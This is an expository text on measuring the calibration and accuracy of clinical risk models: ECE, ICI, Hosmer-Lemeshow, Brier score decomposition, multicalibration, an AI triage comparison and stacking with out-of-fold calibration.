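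The integrated calibration index (ICI) uses the smoothed curve instead of bins. It is the average absolute difference between each patient's risk estimate and the height of the curve at that estimate. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of those differences. E90 is worth reporting for safety because the average can be small even when the errors for a minority of patients are large. ADNEX had an ICI of 0.094, close to its ECE. The ICI depends on the choice of smoother, just as the ECE depends on the choice of bins, and every estimator involves a choice of this kind. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions, nobody can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error from a finite sample.

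Even a perfect model scores above 0 on these measures in practice. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each and scored a model that gave every patient the exact true probability. Its average ECE was 0.033 and its average ICI was 0.021. When they randomly shifted nearly every patient's probability up or down by 4 percentage points, the ECE rose only to 0.036. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) likewise found that in small samples a perfectly calibrated model can have a worse ECE than a mediocre one. A hospital that compared two vendors' ECEs from tests of different sizes could therefore prefer the worse product.

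A useless model can have an ECE of exactly 0. If a developer gave each of the 894 women in the ADNEX study a risk of 48.5%, they would all fall into one group whose average estimate equals its observed frequency, so the ECE would be 0, compared with 0.091 for ADNEX. Yet at a 10% threshold, every woman would have advanced surgery. The O:E ratio would also be 1 and the ICI about 0.

### Why statisticians discourage the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

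Medical papers have long reported the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which also sorts patients into groups, usually ten. It adds up

(O_g − E_g)² / (E_g × (1 − E_g/n_g))

over the groups, where O_g is the number of events in group g and E_g is the sum of its estimates. A large total gives a small P value, which is evidence against perfect calibration.

The total grows with the number of patients even if the error stays the same. Suppose one group has an average estimate of 10% and an observed frequency of 12%. With 100 patients, the group adds (12 − 10)²/9, or 0.44, to the total. With 10,000 patients, it adds 44. In a typical test with ten groups, a total of about 15.5 is enough for a P value of 0.05. A badly calibrated model can therefore pass the test in a small study, and a model whose errors would not change any decision can fail it in a very large one. The P value also does not show whether the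 estimates are too high or too low, or by how much.

*Metabolic correlates of endoscopy-confirmed reflux esophagitis in hospital-based patients* compared several models for predicting inflammation of the gullet in people with type 2 diabetes. One had a slope of 0.695 and an intercept of −0.275 and passed the test with a P value of 0.693. Another had a slope of 0.863 and an intercept of −0.125, both closer to the targets, but failed with a P value of 0.043. The hepatitis B study with the suspiciously perfect slope cites P values above 0.05 as support for good calibration, an inference that critics of the test warn against.

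Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, objected that the result also depends on the arbitrary number of groups, and they proposed a test that requires no grouping. The evaluator sorts patients by estimate and keeps a running total of outcome minus estimate. If the model is calibrated, the total fluctuates around 0 like a random walk. If the model underestimates risk in some range, the total climbs steadily there. The test combines the total's final value, which reflects mean calibration, with its largest departure from a straight line between start and finish. In almost all their simulations, it detected miscalibration more often than an earlier test of the same type. Because it is still a significance test, it should be used alongside the plot.

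### ADNEX before and after recalibration

Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the ADNEX estimates by logistic recalibration, which adjusts the intercept and slope to fit the observed outcomes. The table gives the results at a 10% decision threshold for advanced surgery. The numbers of women were calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
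| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Women with cancer at or above 10% (of 434) | 414 | 427 |
| Women with benign tumours at or above 10% (of 460) | 164 | 269 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |

The ECE fell because the main error was a shift in one direction, which a new intercept can remove. But the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women. The O:E ratio, intercept and slope therefore had to reach their targets exactly, so they are no evidence that the correction works. The ECE of 0.017 is probably too low as well. Its confidence interval, 0.019 to 0.050, does not contain it because the researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 894 patients, which adds noise, and noise raises the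 ECE. Testing the correction on new women would give a fairer estimate of the remaining error.

Net benefit barely changed because few decisions changed, and the benefits and harms of those changes nearly cancelled out. The correction moved 118 women from below the threshold to above it, of whom 13 had cancer and 105 did not. At a 10% threshold, nine needless operations offset one cancer found, so the gain is 13 − 105/9, or about 1.3 cancers among 894 women. The other 776 women stayed on the same side of the threshold, so changes in their estimates did not affect net benefit. There was also little room for improvement, since advanced surgery for every woman would give a net benefit of 0.428 and a perfect model would give 0.485.

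The 118 women also provide a check on the claim that a displayed 10% means a true risk of 20%. Their original estimates lay between roughly 4% and 10%, so doubling would put their true risk between about 8% and 20%. The observed frequency was 11% (13 of 118), towards the low end of that range, though with so few cancers the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%. The intercept is a single number fitted to all 894 women, so it may overstate the error near the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues found that even without recalibration, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either simple policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%. The correction matters more for what doctors tell patients. A woman told her risk is 40% when it is nearer 60% may make different plans, even if she has the same operation.

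Accuracy, the share of women the model puts on the correct side of the threshold, fell for a different reason. It treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. The recalibrated model missed 13 fewer cancers but flagged 105 more benign tumours, so it misclassified 92 more women, 10% of the total. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold.

The simulation described above shows that accuracy can be badly misleading. At a 10% threshold, the model that gave the true probabilities had an accuracy of 0.41. A distorted model that divided every risk below 50% by ten and raised every higher risk to nearly 100% had the highest accuracy, 0.74. Its net benefit was only 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities and about 0.227 for acting on everyone, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would have picked a harmful model.

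Results differ in other groups of women. In *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, which included women managed with and without surgery, ADNEX had an intercept of 0.19 and a slope of 1.11, and calibration varied between centres. With that intercept and a slope of 1, a displayed risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 12%. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model*, which studied only women selected for surgery, the intercept was 0.865, so with a slope of 1 a displayed 10% corresponds to about 21%. One plausible explanation is that surgeons now operate on fewer harmless-looking tumours, so the women who do have surgery are more likely to have cancer than their scans alone would suggest. A correction fitted to surgical patients would probably overestimate risk in a clinic that also manages women without surgery.

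### How many patients a validation needs

A long-standing rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced it with calculations for each measure. For the O:E ratio, the number of patients is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²),

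where φ is the expected prevalence and SE is the largest acceptable standard error of ln(O:E). If the prevalence is 50% and researchers want a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.1, the SE is 0.051 and they need 385 patients. At a prevalence of 10%, the same precision takes 3,461 patients. Researchers may accept less, since 10% of a 10% risk is only one percentage point. With an interval from about 0.7 to 1.4, they would need 294.

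Estimating the slope usually requires more patients than estimating the other measures, especially when most patients have similar risk estimates, because the data then contain little information about the slope. For a model of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, an interval 0.2 wide around the slope requires 2,407 patients, of whom about 529 would have a clot. For a model of mechanical heart valve failure, which affects 1.8% of patients, precise estimates of calibration and discrimination require at least 9,835 patients, of whom only 177 would have the event. In the ADNEX study, which included 434 cancers, the interval for the slope was about 0.22 wide.

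Those numbers are minimums, because they cover only the overall ratio and the slope. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated the calibration curve itself, using a model that predicts whether a patient in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 curves from 100 random samples of different sizes.

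| Patients in each sample | Patients with the event | Typical spread between the 100 curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | about 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | about 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

With only 100 patients, the calibration curves varied so much that they were nearly meaningless. Among people with an estimated risk below 5%, the observed frequency ranged from 0 to about 30% across curves, although the model was correct for all of them. Riley and colleagues considered 949 patients a sensible target because more than doubling that number narrowed the spread only slightly. They add that the curve must be precise at least around the decision thresholds. A sample large enough to estimate the calibration slope may not be large enough for that.

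### Patient subgroups and multicalibration

A precise calibration plot can still hide errors that affect one kind of patient. The 200 women, for example, all had an estimate of 10%, which was too high for the younger half and too low for the older half. A larger sample or a better smoother would not reveal such an error. It can be especially large in a small subgroup, because a slight opposite error among the many other patients is enough to cancel it.

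To find such errors, evaluators plot calibration separately for each subgroup. Van Calster and colleagues did this for women before and after menopause, and they recommend it for minority or otherwise sensitive groups, whether or not the model uses the characteristic that defines the group as a predictor. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* reports calibration by subgroup for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. For recurrence in or near the treated breast, the five-year ICI was 0.003 in patients who had surgery first and 0.019 in patients who had drug treatment before surgery. The error was more than 3 percentage points for a tenth of the patients who had drug treatment first.

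Part of that difference may be chance. The confidence interval for the drug-first group, from 0.009 to 0.032, is much wider, which suggests fewer patients or fewer recurrences. Noise raises the ICI just as it raises the ECE, so evaluators who compare subgroups need enough patients in each. At a prevalence of 10%, estimating the O:E ratio precisely takes 3,461 patients, so doing it in each of 20 subgroups that do not overlap would take about 69,000. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated in all 20 subgroups, about one will fail a test at the 5% level.

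In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration. The developer lists a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and women over 70 with diabetes. For each subgroup S and each estimate r, P(event | estimate = r, patient in S) must equal r within a chosen tolerance. Multicalibration falls between moderate and strong calibration.

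Developers can meet this standard by correcting the estimates repeatedly. An algorithm searches for a subgroup and a level of risk where the average estimate differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, shifts those patients' estimates by the difference, and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared error on the data in use by the square of the difference times the share of patients affected. That error cannot fall below 0, so the process must end. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the algorithm would move the 100 younger women in the earlier example from 10% to 4% and the 100 older women from 10% to 16%.

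The guarantee covers only listed subgroups with enough patients, because in a very small subgroup the algorithm would be fitting noise. It also covers only characteristics that the hospital records. If a hospital does not record ethnicity, for example, nobody there can check whether its risk estimates are equally accurate across ethnic groups.

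## Using the Brier score and knowing what it hides

Each correction in the multicalibration algorithm lowers the mean squared difference between the risk estimates and the outcomes. That quantity is the Brier score. For N patients with risk estimates p_i and outcomes y_i, coded 1 or 0,

Brier score = Σ (p_i − y_i)² / N.

An estimate of 12% adds 0.12², or 0.0144, to the sum if the woman's tumour is benign and 0.88², or 0.7744, if it is malignant. The score lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Brier's original 1950 version added the squared errors for both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values were twice as large. Medical papers normally use the smaller version for binary outcomes.

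### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose that a share q of the women with a certain set of characteristics have cancer, and the model gives all of them the estimate p. On average, each woman adds

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) exists because some of these women have cancer and others do not, and no model can reduce it without more information about them. The term (p − q)² is the squared error in the estimate and is zero only when p equals q, so a developer cannot improve the expected score by moving the probabilities away from the truth. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper.

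The Brier score has its best expected value only when the estimates equal the true probabilities, but some similar measures lack this property. The mean absolute error, for example, averages the differences without squaring them. If 12% of a group of women have cancer, telling each of them that her risk is 12% gives a mean absolute error of 0.21, but telling them all that their risk is zero gives 0.12. A developer who minimised absolute error would therefore push every risk below 50% towards zero. Van Calster and colleagues warn against the measure for this reason in their 2024 guidance. The true probabilities do achieve the best expected AUROC and net benefit, but so do many wrong ones. Dividing every true probability by ten, for example, leaves the AUROC unchanged.

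Because the Brier score squares errors, small ones barely change it. If the model gives the women with a 12% risk an estimate of 6%, their expected score rises only from 0.1056 to 0.1092, although they now fall below the 10% threshold for referral. Squaring also penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) repeats an example in which a patient's true risk is 10%. An estimate of 0% has an expected score of 0.10 and an estimate of 25% has one of 0.1125. The estimate of 0% therefore ranks higher, even though it gives a doctor no reason to investigate further.

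### The scaled Brier score

A Brier score of 0.09 is hard to interpret without knowing how common the event is. A model that assigns every patient a risk equal to the prevalence π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the event, 0.09 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. For a rare event, a model that does not distinguish between patients can therefore have a score that looks excellent.

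The scaled Brier score, also called the index of prediction accuracy, uses that uninformative model as its baseline:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π)).

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a model that does only as well as giving every patient the prevalence as their estimated risk, and negative for one that does worse. It reaches 1 only if every estimate is exactly 0 or 1 and every estimate is right. Hoessly points out that a score of 1 more likely indicates a mistake in the analysis than a perfect model, because most real patients' risks lie between 0 and 1.

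In the hypothetical clinic, where the prevalence is 14.5%, the baseline is 0.145 × 0.855, or 0.12398. The calibrated model, with its groups of 500, 300 and 200 patients at 4%, 15% and 40%, scores 0.10545. Its scaled score is 14.9%, which may look poor for a model whose probabilities are all correct. Only a model that separated the patients further could do better.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

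In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Put all patients with the same estimate p_k into group k. Let w_k be the group's share of all patients and o_k the observed frequency of the event in it. Within the group, the earlier calculation applies with o_k in place of q, so the average squared error is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over the groups gives

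Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² + Σ w_k o_k(1 − o_k).

The observed frequencies average to the prevalence π, and their squares average to π² plus the variance of the frequencies, Σ w_k (o_k − π)². The second sum is therefore π(1 − π) − Σ w_k (o_k − π)², and so

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − π)² + π(1 − π).

- Reliability is the first term. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. The expected calibration error averages the same gaps without squaring them.
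- Resolution is the term with the minus sign. It is large when the groups have very different frequencies of the event, which requires good discrimination.
- Uncertainty, π(1 − π), depends only on the patients and is the same for every model tested on them.

The scaled score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. This decomposition is exact when the model gives only a limited set of values. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) notes that an analyst has to group continuous estimates, typically into tenths, which makes the decomposition approximate.

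The calibrated model has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.01853. Subtracting the resolution from the uncertainty of 0.12398 gives the score of 0.10545. The groups at 4% and 40% account for almost all of the resolution. The 300 patients at 15% add less than 0.00001 because their risk is so close to the prevalence of 14.5%. However, their biopsy decisions depend most on an accurate estimate, since they lie just above the 10% threshold.

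### Models X and Y

Two faulty versions of the clinic's model illustrate the consequences. Model X gives the 15% group an estimate of 7.5%, and Model Y gives the 40% group an estimate of 60%. Both are otherwise correct. The table compares them with the calibrated model, three models from the earlier decision curve example, and a model that uses the prevalence as everyone's estimate.

| Model | Estimates for the three groups | Reliability | Brier score | Scaled score | Net benefit at 10% |
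|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4%, 15%, 40% | 0 | 0.10545 | 14.9% | 0.083 |
| Model X | 4%, 7.5%, 40% | 0.00169 | 0.10714 | 13.6% | 0.067 |
| Model Y | 4%, 15%, 60% | 0.00800 | 0.11345 | 8.5% | 0.083 |
| Every risk halved | 2%, 7.5%, 20% | 0.00989 | 0.11534 | 7.0% | 0.067 |
| Prevalence for everyone | 14.5%, 14.5%, 14.5% | 0 | 0.12398 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Every risk divided by five | 0.8%, 3%, 8% | 0.02531 | 0.13076 | −5.5% | 0 |
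| Every risk doubled | 8%, 30%, 80% | 0.03955 | 0.14500 | −17.0% | 0.083 |

Model X has a better Brier score than model Y. At a 10% threshold, however, a clinic that used X would not biopsy the 300 patients in the middle group, 45 of whom have cancer. A clinic that used Y would make the same decisions as one that used the calibrated model. Y scores worse because its error is 20 percentage points and X's is 7.5, and after squaring, the larger error adds more to the score even though it affects fewer patients. The Brier score doesn't account for whether the threshold lies between the estimated and true risk.

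In the last two rows, which are more extreme, dividing every risk by five leaves all 145 cancers without a biopsy and doubling every risk changes no decision at this threshold, yet dividing by five gives the better score. The doubled estimates score 0.145, the same as giving all 1,000 patients a risk of zero, because the formula for the expected score gives q for both p = 2q and p = 0.

Y's error is harmful because doctors would tell 200 people that they probably have cancer when they probably do not. The Brier score captures this error, unlike net benefit at a 10% threshold, but it does not measure how safe the decisions are.

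### Scores from different patients

Because uncertainty depends on the patients, Brier scores from different populations are a poor basis for comparing models. Hoessly demonstrated this with data from a US national health survey, using one logistic regression to predict smoking, which 26.3% of the participants reported, and another to predict osteoporosis, which 7% had. Hoessly treated the regressions' estimates as the participants' true risks and repeatedly generated random outcomes from them, so a model that gave exactly those risks was perfect by construction.

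With 1,000 people per simulation, the perfect smoking model had a median Brier score of 0.168, while an osteoporosis model that added 10 percentage points to everyone's risk had a median of 0.064. The osteoporosis model would put the average risk at about 17% when it was really 7%, yet a buyer comparing the two scores would think it was much better.

Scaling corrects the order here. With the prevalences above, the perfect smoking model has a scaled score of about 13% and the biased osteoporosis model about 2%. But a perfect osteoporosis model, with a median Brier score of 0.054, would have a scaled score of about 17%, so two perfect models can still have different scaled scores. In the journal version of the paper, Hoessly (2026) advises against comparing even scaled scores across datasets.

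Brier scores from different populations are not comparable even when the prevalence is the same. Suppose half the patients have the event in each of three populations. If everyone's true risk is 50%, a model that predicts every risk correctly scores 0.25. If the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it scores about 0.17, and if every risk is either 0 or 100%, it scores 0. Nobody can observe the true risks, so a hospital cannot tell which of these populations its own patients resemble. It therefore cannot compare two vendors' models using Brier scores from their separate trials.

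Chance also affects the Brier score. In Hoessly's simulations of 300 patients with true risks between 0 and 20%, the perfect model scored worse than the prevalence baseline in about 6% of samples. A scaled score near zero in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model is useless.

### Does the score measure clinical usefulness?

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, objected to papers that recommended models to clinicians based on their Brier scores. One such paper had used the score to choose models for setting fertility treatment doses. Assel and colleagues tested the score in situations where the right choice was clear in advance.

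In one example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if doctors miss it and easy to treat if they find it. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm in half of the healthy patients. The other detects only half of the cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the healthy patients. Doctors should prefer the first test because it is more sensitive, but the Brier score, where lower is better, is better for the second. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the Brier score is the share of wrong results, which is 0.41 for the first test and 0.14 for the second. At a 5% treatment threshold, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169, compared with 0.158 for treating everyone and 0.098 for the second test.

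This is arguably unfair to the tests, because no one believes that a positive result means certainty. Assel and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the actual frequency of disease after each result. The scores moved closer, to 0.139 and 0.117, but their order stayed the same.

They also compared two versions of a risk model with an AUROC of 0.75, one that multiplied the odds of disease by 2.7 and one that divided them by 2.7. Overestimating is the safer error when a missed case is much worse than a needless treatment, and the overestimating version had higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. Its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.154, because for an uncommon event the same change in odds moves a probability further up than down. For example, a 20% risk becomes about 40% in the overestimating version and 8% in the other.

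Assel and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether a model belongs in a clinic or which of two models doctors should use. But they wrote that they use it themselves in the early stages of building a model.

Later work has accepted the objection and found where it comes from. At a threshold t, let FP be the number of false positives and FN the number of patients with the event whom the model puts below the threshold. The loss from both kinds of error is

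L(t) = t × FP/N + (1 − t) × FN/N.

L(t) weights the errors in the same ratio as net benefit does. Zhu and colleagues use an old result from scoring-rule theory to show that the Brier score is twice the average of L(t) over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. A threshold of 90%, at which a needless biopsy is nine times as bad as a missed cancer, therefore counts as much as a threshold of 10%. In the clinic, all of Y's penalty of 0.008 comes from thresholds between 40% and 60%, which hardly any doctor would use for a biopsy. X's penalty of 0.0017 comes from thresholds between 7.5% and 15%.

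A Brier curve makes this visible by plotting 2L(t) against the threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. Millard and Flach show that at any given threshold, the curve and net benefit favour the same model. At 10%, the calibrated model and Y both have a loss of 0.111, and X has a loss of 0.141. A difference in height means the same thing at every threshold, unlike on a decision curve. The plot can also include the lowest loss that the model's ranking allows at each threshold. The gap between that line and the curve is the loss that recalibration could remove, so a developer can see whether that loss occurs at the thresholds doctors use.

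#### Limiting or weighting the thresholds

One solution is to average only over the thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives a simple way to do this. For a range from 5% to 20%, the analyst replaces every estimate below 5% with 5% and every estimate above 20% with 20%, then computes the Brier score. The analyst subtracts the score that the outcomes themselves, treated as estimates, would get after the same replacement, and divides by the width of the range, 0.15. In the clinic, the calibrated model and Y both get 0.124 and X gets 0.135. The order of the two extreme models also reverses, with the model that doubles every risk getting 0.134 and the one that divides every risk by five getting 0.227.

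Flores and colleagues applied the method to decisions about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Authorities have recommended it at risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. On a large US dataset, two logistic regressions and a standard machine learning model all had a Brier score of 0.0263. A version of the machine learning model adapted to a 2% threshold had a much worse score of 0.0415. However, when the Brier score was limited to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the adapted model scored 0.000545, against 0.000662 for each of the others. By that measure, it was the best model for deciding about tamoxifen.

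It would be a poor model for telling a woman her risk. The limited score treats every estimate above 3% as if it were 3%, so a model could give 40% to a woman whose risk is 4% without penalty. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it does not distinguish Y from the calibrated model.

Zhu and colleagues keep every threshold but give more weight to the likely ones. They describe a way to derive the weights from doctors' treatment decisions on example patients. In one simulation, half the patients had the event. One model's only fault was exaggerating risks above 50%, and another's was understating risks below 50%. Both had an ordinary scaled score of 14.5%, compared with 20.3% for the correct model. When most of the weight was on thresholds below 50%, the model that exaggerated high risks scored almost as well as the correct one (0.108 against 0.107), while the model that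 understated low risks did worse, at 0.123.

The researchers also tested the weighted Brier score on men with prostate cancer whose doctors were monitoring them with repeated biopsies and had to decide who could skip the next one. One model was trained on accurate biopsy results. The second was trained on results to which the researchers had added errors, but it had an extra, simulated predictor. The second model had the higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.76, but overestimated risk. The first, which was well calibrated, had a slightly better ordinary Brier score, but chance could explain the difference. When the weight was concentrated on risk thresholds around one in eight, the first model was clearly better, and it also had the higher net benefit.

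These variants answer the criticism only by adding the information that Assel and colleagues said the Brier score lacked. Anyone who can specify a range of thresholds can also plot a decision curve over it. The limited or weighted score is most useful when a developer has dozens of candidate models and needs one number to rank them.

### When Brier score and F1 disagree

Model rankings depended on the measure in a recent study of patient triage. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 135 decision points from 62 cases. At each point, the model divided its probability among four actions: asking for more information, self-care, a nonurgent appointment and urgent care. One model, Jev, is built to return probabilities over a fixed list of options. The others are general language models that the researchers asked for probabilities.

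With more than two options, researchers use Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors over all the options. A model that gives each of the four actions a 25% probability scores 0.75² for the correct one plus 0.25² for each of the other three, a total of 0.75. A score of 0.61 is better than guessing on this scale but much worse than guessing on the scale for a single event.

The study also reports macro-F1. For each action, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's choices of that action that are correct) and recall (the share of cases needing that action for which the model chooses it). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four actions.

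| Model | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Found, of 37 points that needed more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 |
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 |

Jev came fourth by macro-F1 and first by Brier score, and DeepSeek Flash had the lowest ECE. Macro-F1 depends only on each model's top choice, whereas the Brier score depends on how the model spread its probability over all four actions. The top three Brier scores are close for a sample of 62, so their order could easily change with new cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than uniform guessing.

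Neither the Brier ranking nor the macro-F1 ranking identifies the safest model. Jev, which had the best Brier score, recommended care in 34 of the 37 situations where it should first have asked for more information. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) gives a cancer biopsy example in which F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, although doctors would want the most sensitive one. Both scores leave out how much worse it is to send an urgent patient home than to ask one question too many.

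You et al. then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether more information was needed. Through each of two interfaces, Jev identified 36 of the 37 points where it was, with 54 and 53 false alarms among the other 98. The Brier scores, now on the ordinary scale, were 0.276 and 0.215, a clear difference despite almost no difference in decisions. A constant estimate of 27%, the frequency in separate development data, scored better than both at 0.199.

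### A Brier score in place of a calibration plot

Some papers use the Brier score as their measure of calibration. *MS-MLB* (Simson, Dutta and Bui, 2026) presents a benchmark for distinguishing people with multiple sclerosis from healthy people by gene activity in their blood. It reports the Brier score instead of a calibration curve and uses it as the calibration component of its overall model ranking. The best model scored 0.050 on 29 samples held out for the final test.

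The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that those samples came from 20 patients and 9 healthy people. Always predicting the prevalence would score 0.214, so the model's score of 0.050 shows that it separated the two groups well. It is weak evidence that 80% of people given an estimate of 80% have the disease. One more confidently wrong estimate would add as much as 1/29, or 0.034, raising the score by up to two thirds. The training procedure also added synthetic healthy samples to balance the groups, which tends to distort probabilities, so checking them was especially important. A calibration curve from 29 samples would have been too imprecise to show whether the estimates were calibrated, but its confidence band would have made that imprecision obvious.

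### Comparing models on the same patients

The Brier score is most useful for comparing models on the same patients. Uncertainty is then identical for every model, so a difference in score reflects only calibration and discrimination. Accuracy is a worse guide for choosing between models. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or another strictly proper measure.

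Comparing two versions of one model is even simpler. If a developer corrects the estimates without changing the patients' order or merging groups, resolution also stays the same, so the whole change in the Brier score is a change in reliability. In the clinic, correcting the model that halves every risk lowers the score from 0.11534 to 0.10545, and the 0.00989 difference is the miscalibration removed. The score is therefore a good test of a correction if the developer computes it on patients whose data were not used to fit the correction. The developer should also report net benefit within the agreed range of thresholds, since a correction could lower the score by fixing errors like Y's while introducing one like X's.

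Detecting a small difference in Brier score takes many patients. With the clinic's mix of risks, model X would score better than the calibrated model by chance in about 3% of tests on 1,000 patients and in nearly a third of tests on 100 patients. Hoessly recommends bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by rescoring the model on many random resamples of the patients. When two models are compared, the interval should be for the difference between their scores, with both models scored on the same resample each time.

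## Keeping data back: stacking and out-of-fold predictions

A developer whose model gives inaccurate risk estimates can add a calibrator, a function that turns the model's raw score into a corrected risk estimate. The developer should fit it on patients with known outcomes who were not in the model's training data, even though the training patients are the easiest to find.

### Why training patients mislead a calibrator

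Suppose a developer trains a flexible model on 1,000 patients, 160 of whom have the event. The model gives 800 patients an estimate of 5% and the other 200 an estimate of 60%. The developer then applies it to 1,000 new patients from the same clinic, 160 of whom also have the event.

| Risk estimate | Patients in each set | Events among training patients | Events among new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
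| 5% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 96 (12%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 64 (32%) |

The model has fitted chance patterns in its training patients, so its estimates match their outcome rates exactly. Its AUROC is 0.83 for those patients and 0.62 for the new patients. A calibrator fitted to the training patients leaves every estimate unchanged. One fitted to the new patients raises an estimate of 5% to 12% and lowers an estimate of 60% to 32%.

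At a 10% threshold, a clinic using the unchanged estimates would not act on 96 of the 160 new patients with the event. The estimates' Brier score among the new patients is 0.148, worse than the 0.134 from assigning every patient the prevalence as their risk. The right correction lowers the score to 0.128.

The user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, also warns in *Probability calibration* that a calibrator fitted to training scores gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than they should be.

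*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) measured the effect on non-medical data with a two-stage calibrator and 200 examples. When both stages used the same examples, the ECE was 0.332. Giving half the examples to each stage reduced it to 0.096. Cross-fitting, in which the second stage receives only predictions for examples that the first stage did not train on, reduced it to 0.076.

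Using the same data for training and calibration is not always so harmful. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) reports experiments that did this without noticeable overfitting. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers an explanation by proving that the bias from reuse stays small when a model's predictions reveal little about which examples it was trained on. A logistic regression with six predictors and thousands of patients may meet that condition. A neural network trained on 60 patients probably does not, and the only way to find out is to test it on other patients.

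### Stacking step by step

Keeping patients back leaves fewer for training. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, described a way to use every patient for both purposes. The method, stacking, combines several base models by training a second model on their predictions. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Split the patients into ten groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Train each base model on nine folds and use it to predict the risks of the patients in the tenth.
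3. Repeat this until each fold has been the tenth once. Every patient now has an out-of-fold prediction from each base model, meaning a prediction by a version that was not trained on that patient.
4. Fit the second-level model, with the out-of-fold predictions as its inputs and the patients' outcomes as its target.
5. Refit each base model on all the patients. For a new patient, feed the refitted models' predictions into the second-level model.

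With 10 folds, the developer trains each base model 11 times, once per fold and once more at the end. *Super learning in the SAS system* (2018) gives the general rule as V + 1 training runs for V folds.

Wolpert also considered stacking with only one base model, with the second level estimating and correcting that model's errors. Fitting a calibrator to out-of-fold predictions follows the same idea. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* reports that stacking works best when the second-level model receives the base models' confidence as well as their predicted classes.

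van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, gave the method its other common name and a theoretical guarantee. As the number of patients grows, the stacked model's squared error approaches that of the best combination the second-level model can express. Researchers have since used the method to predict readmission after weight-loss surgery and the severity of covid-19, among other outcomes, according to the review *Prediction models for progression to castration-resistant prostate cancer after androgen deprivation therapy*.

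The guarantee covers average error in large samples. It does not ensure that a model built on 2,000 patients is calibrated near a 10% threshold, or even that the combination predicts better than the best single model in it. *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends treating the combination as one more candidate and choosing whichever does best in cross-validation.

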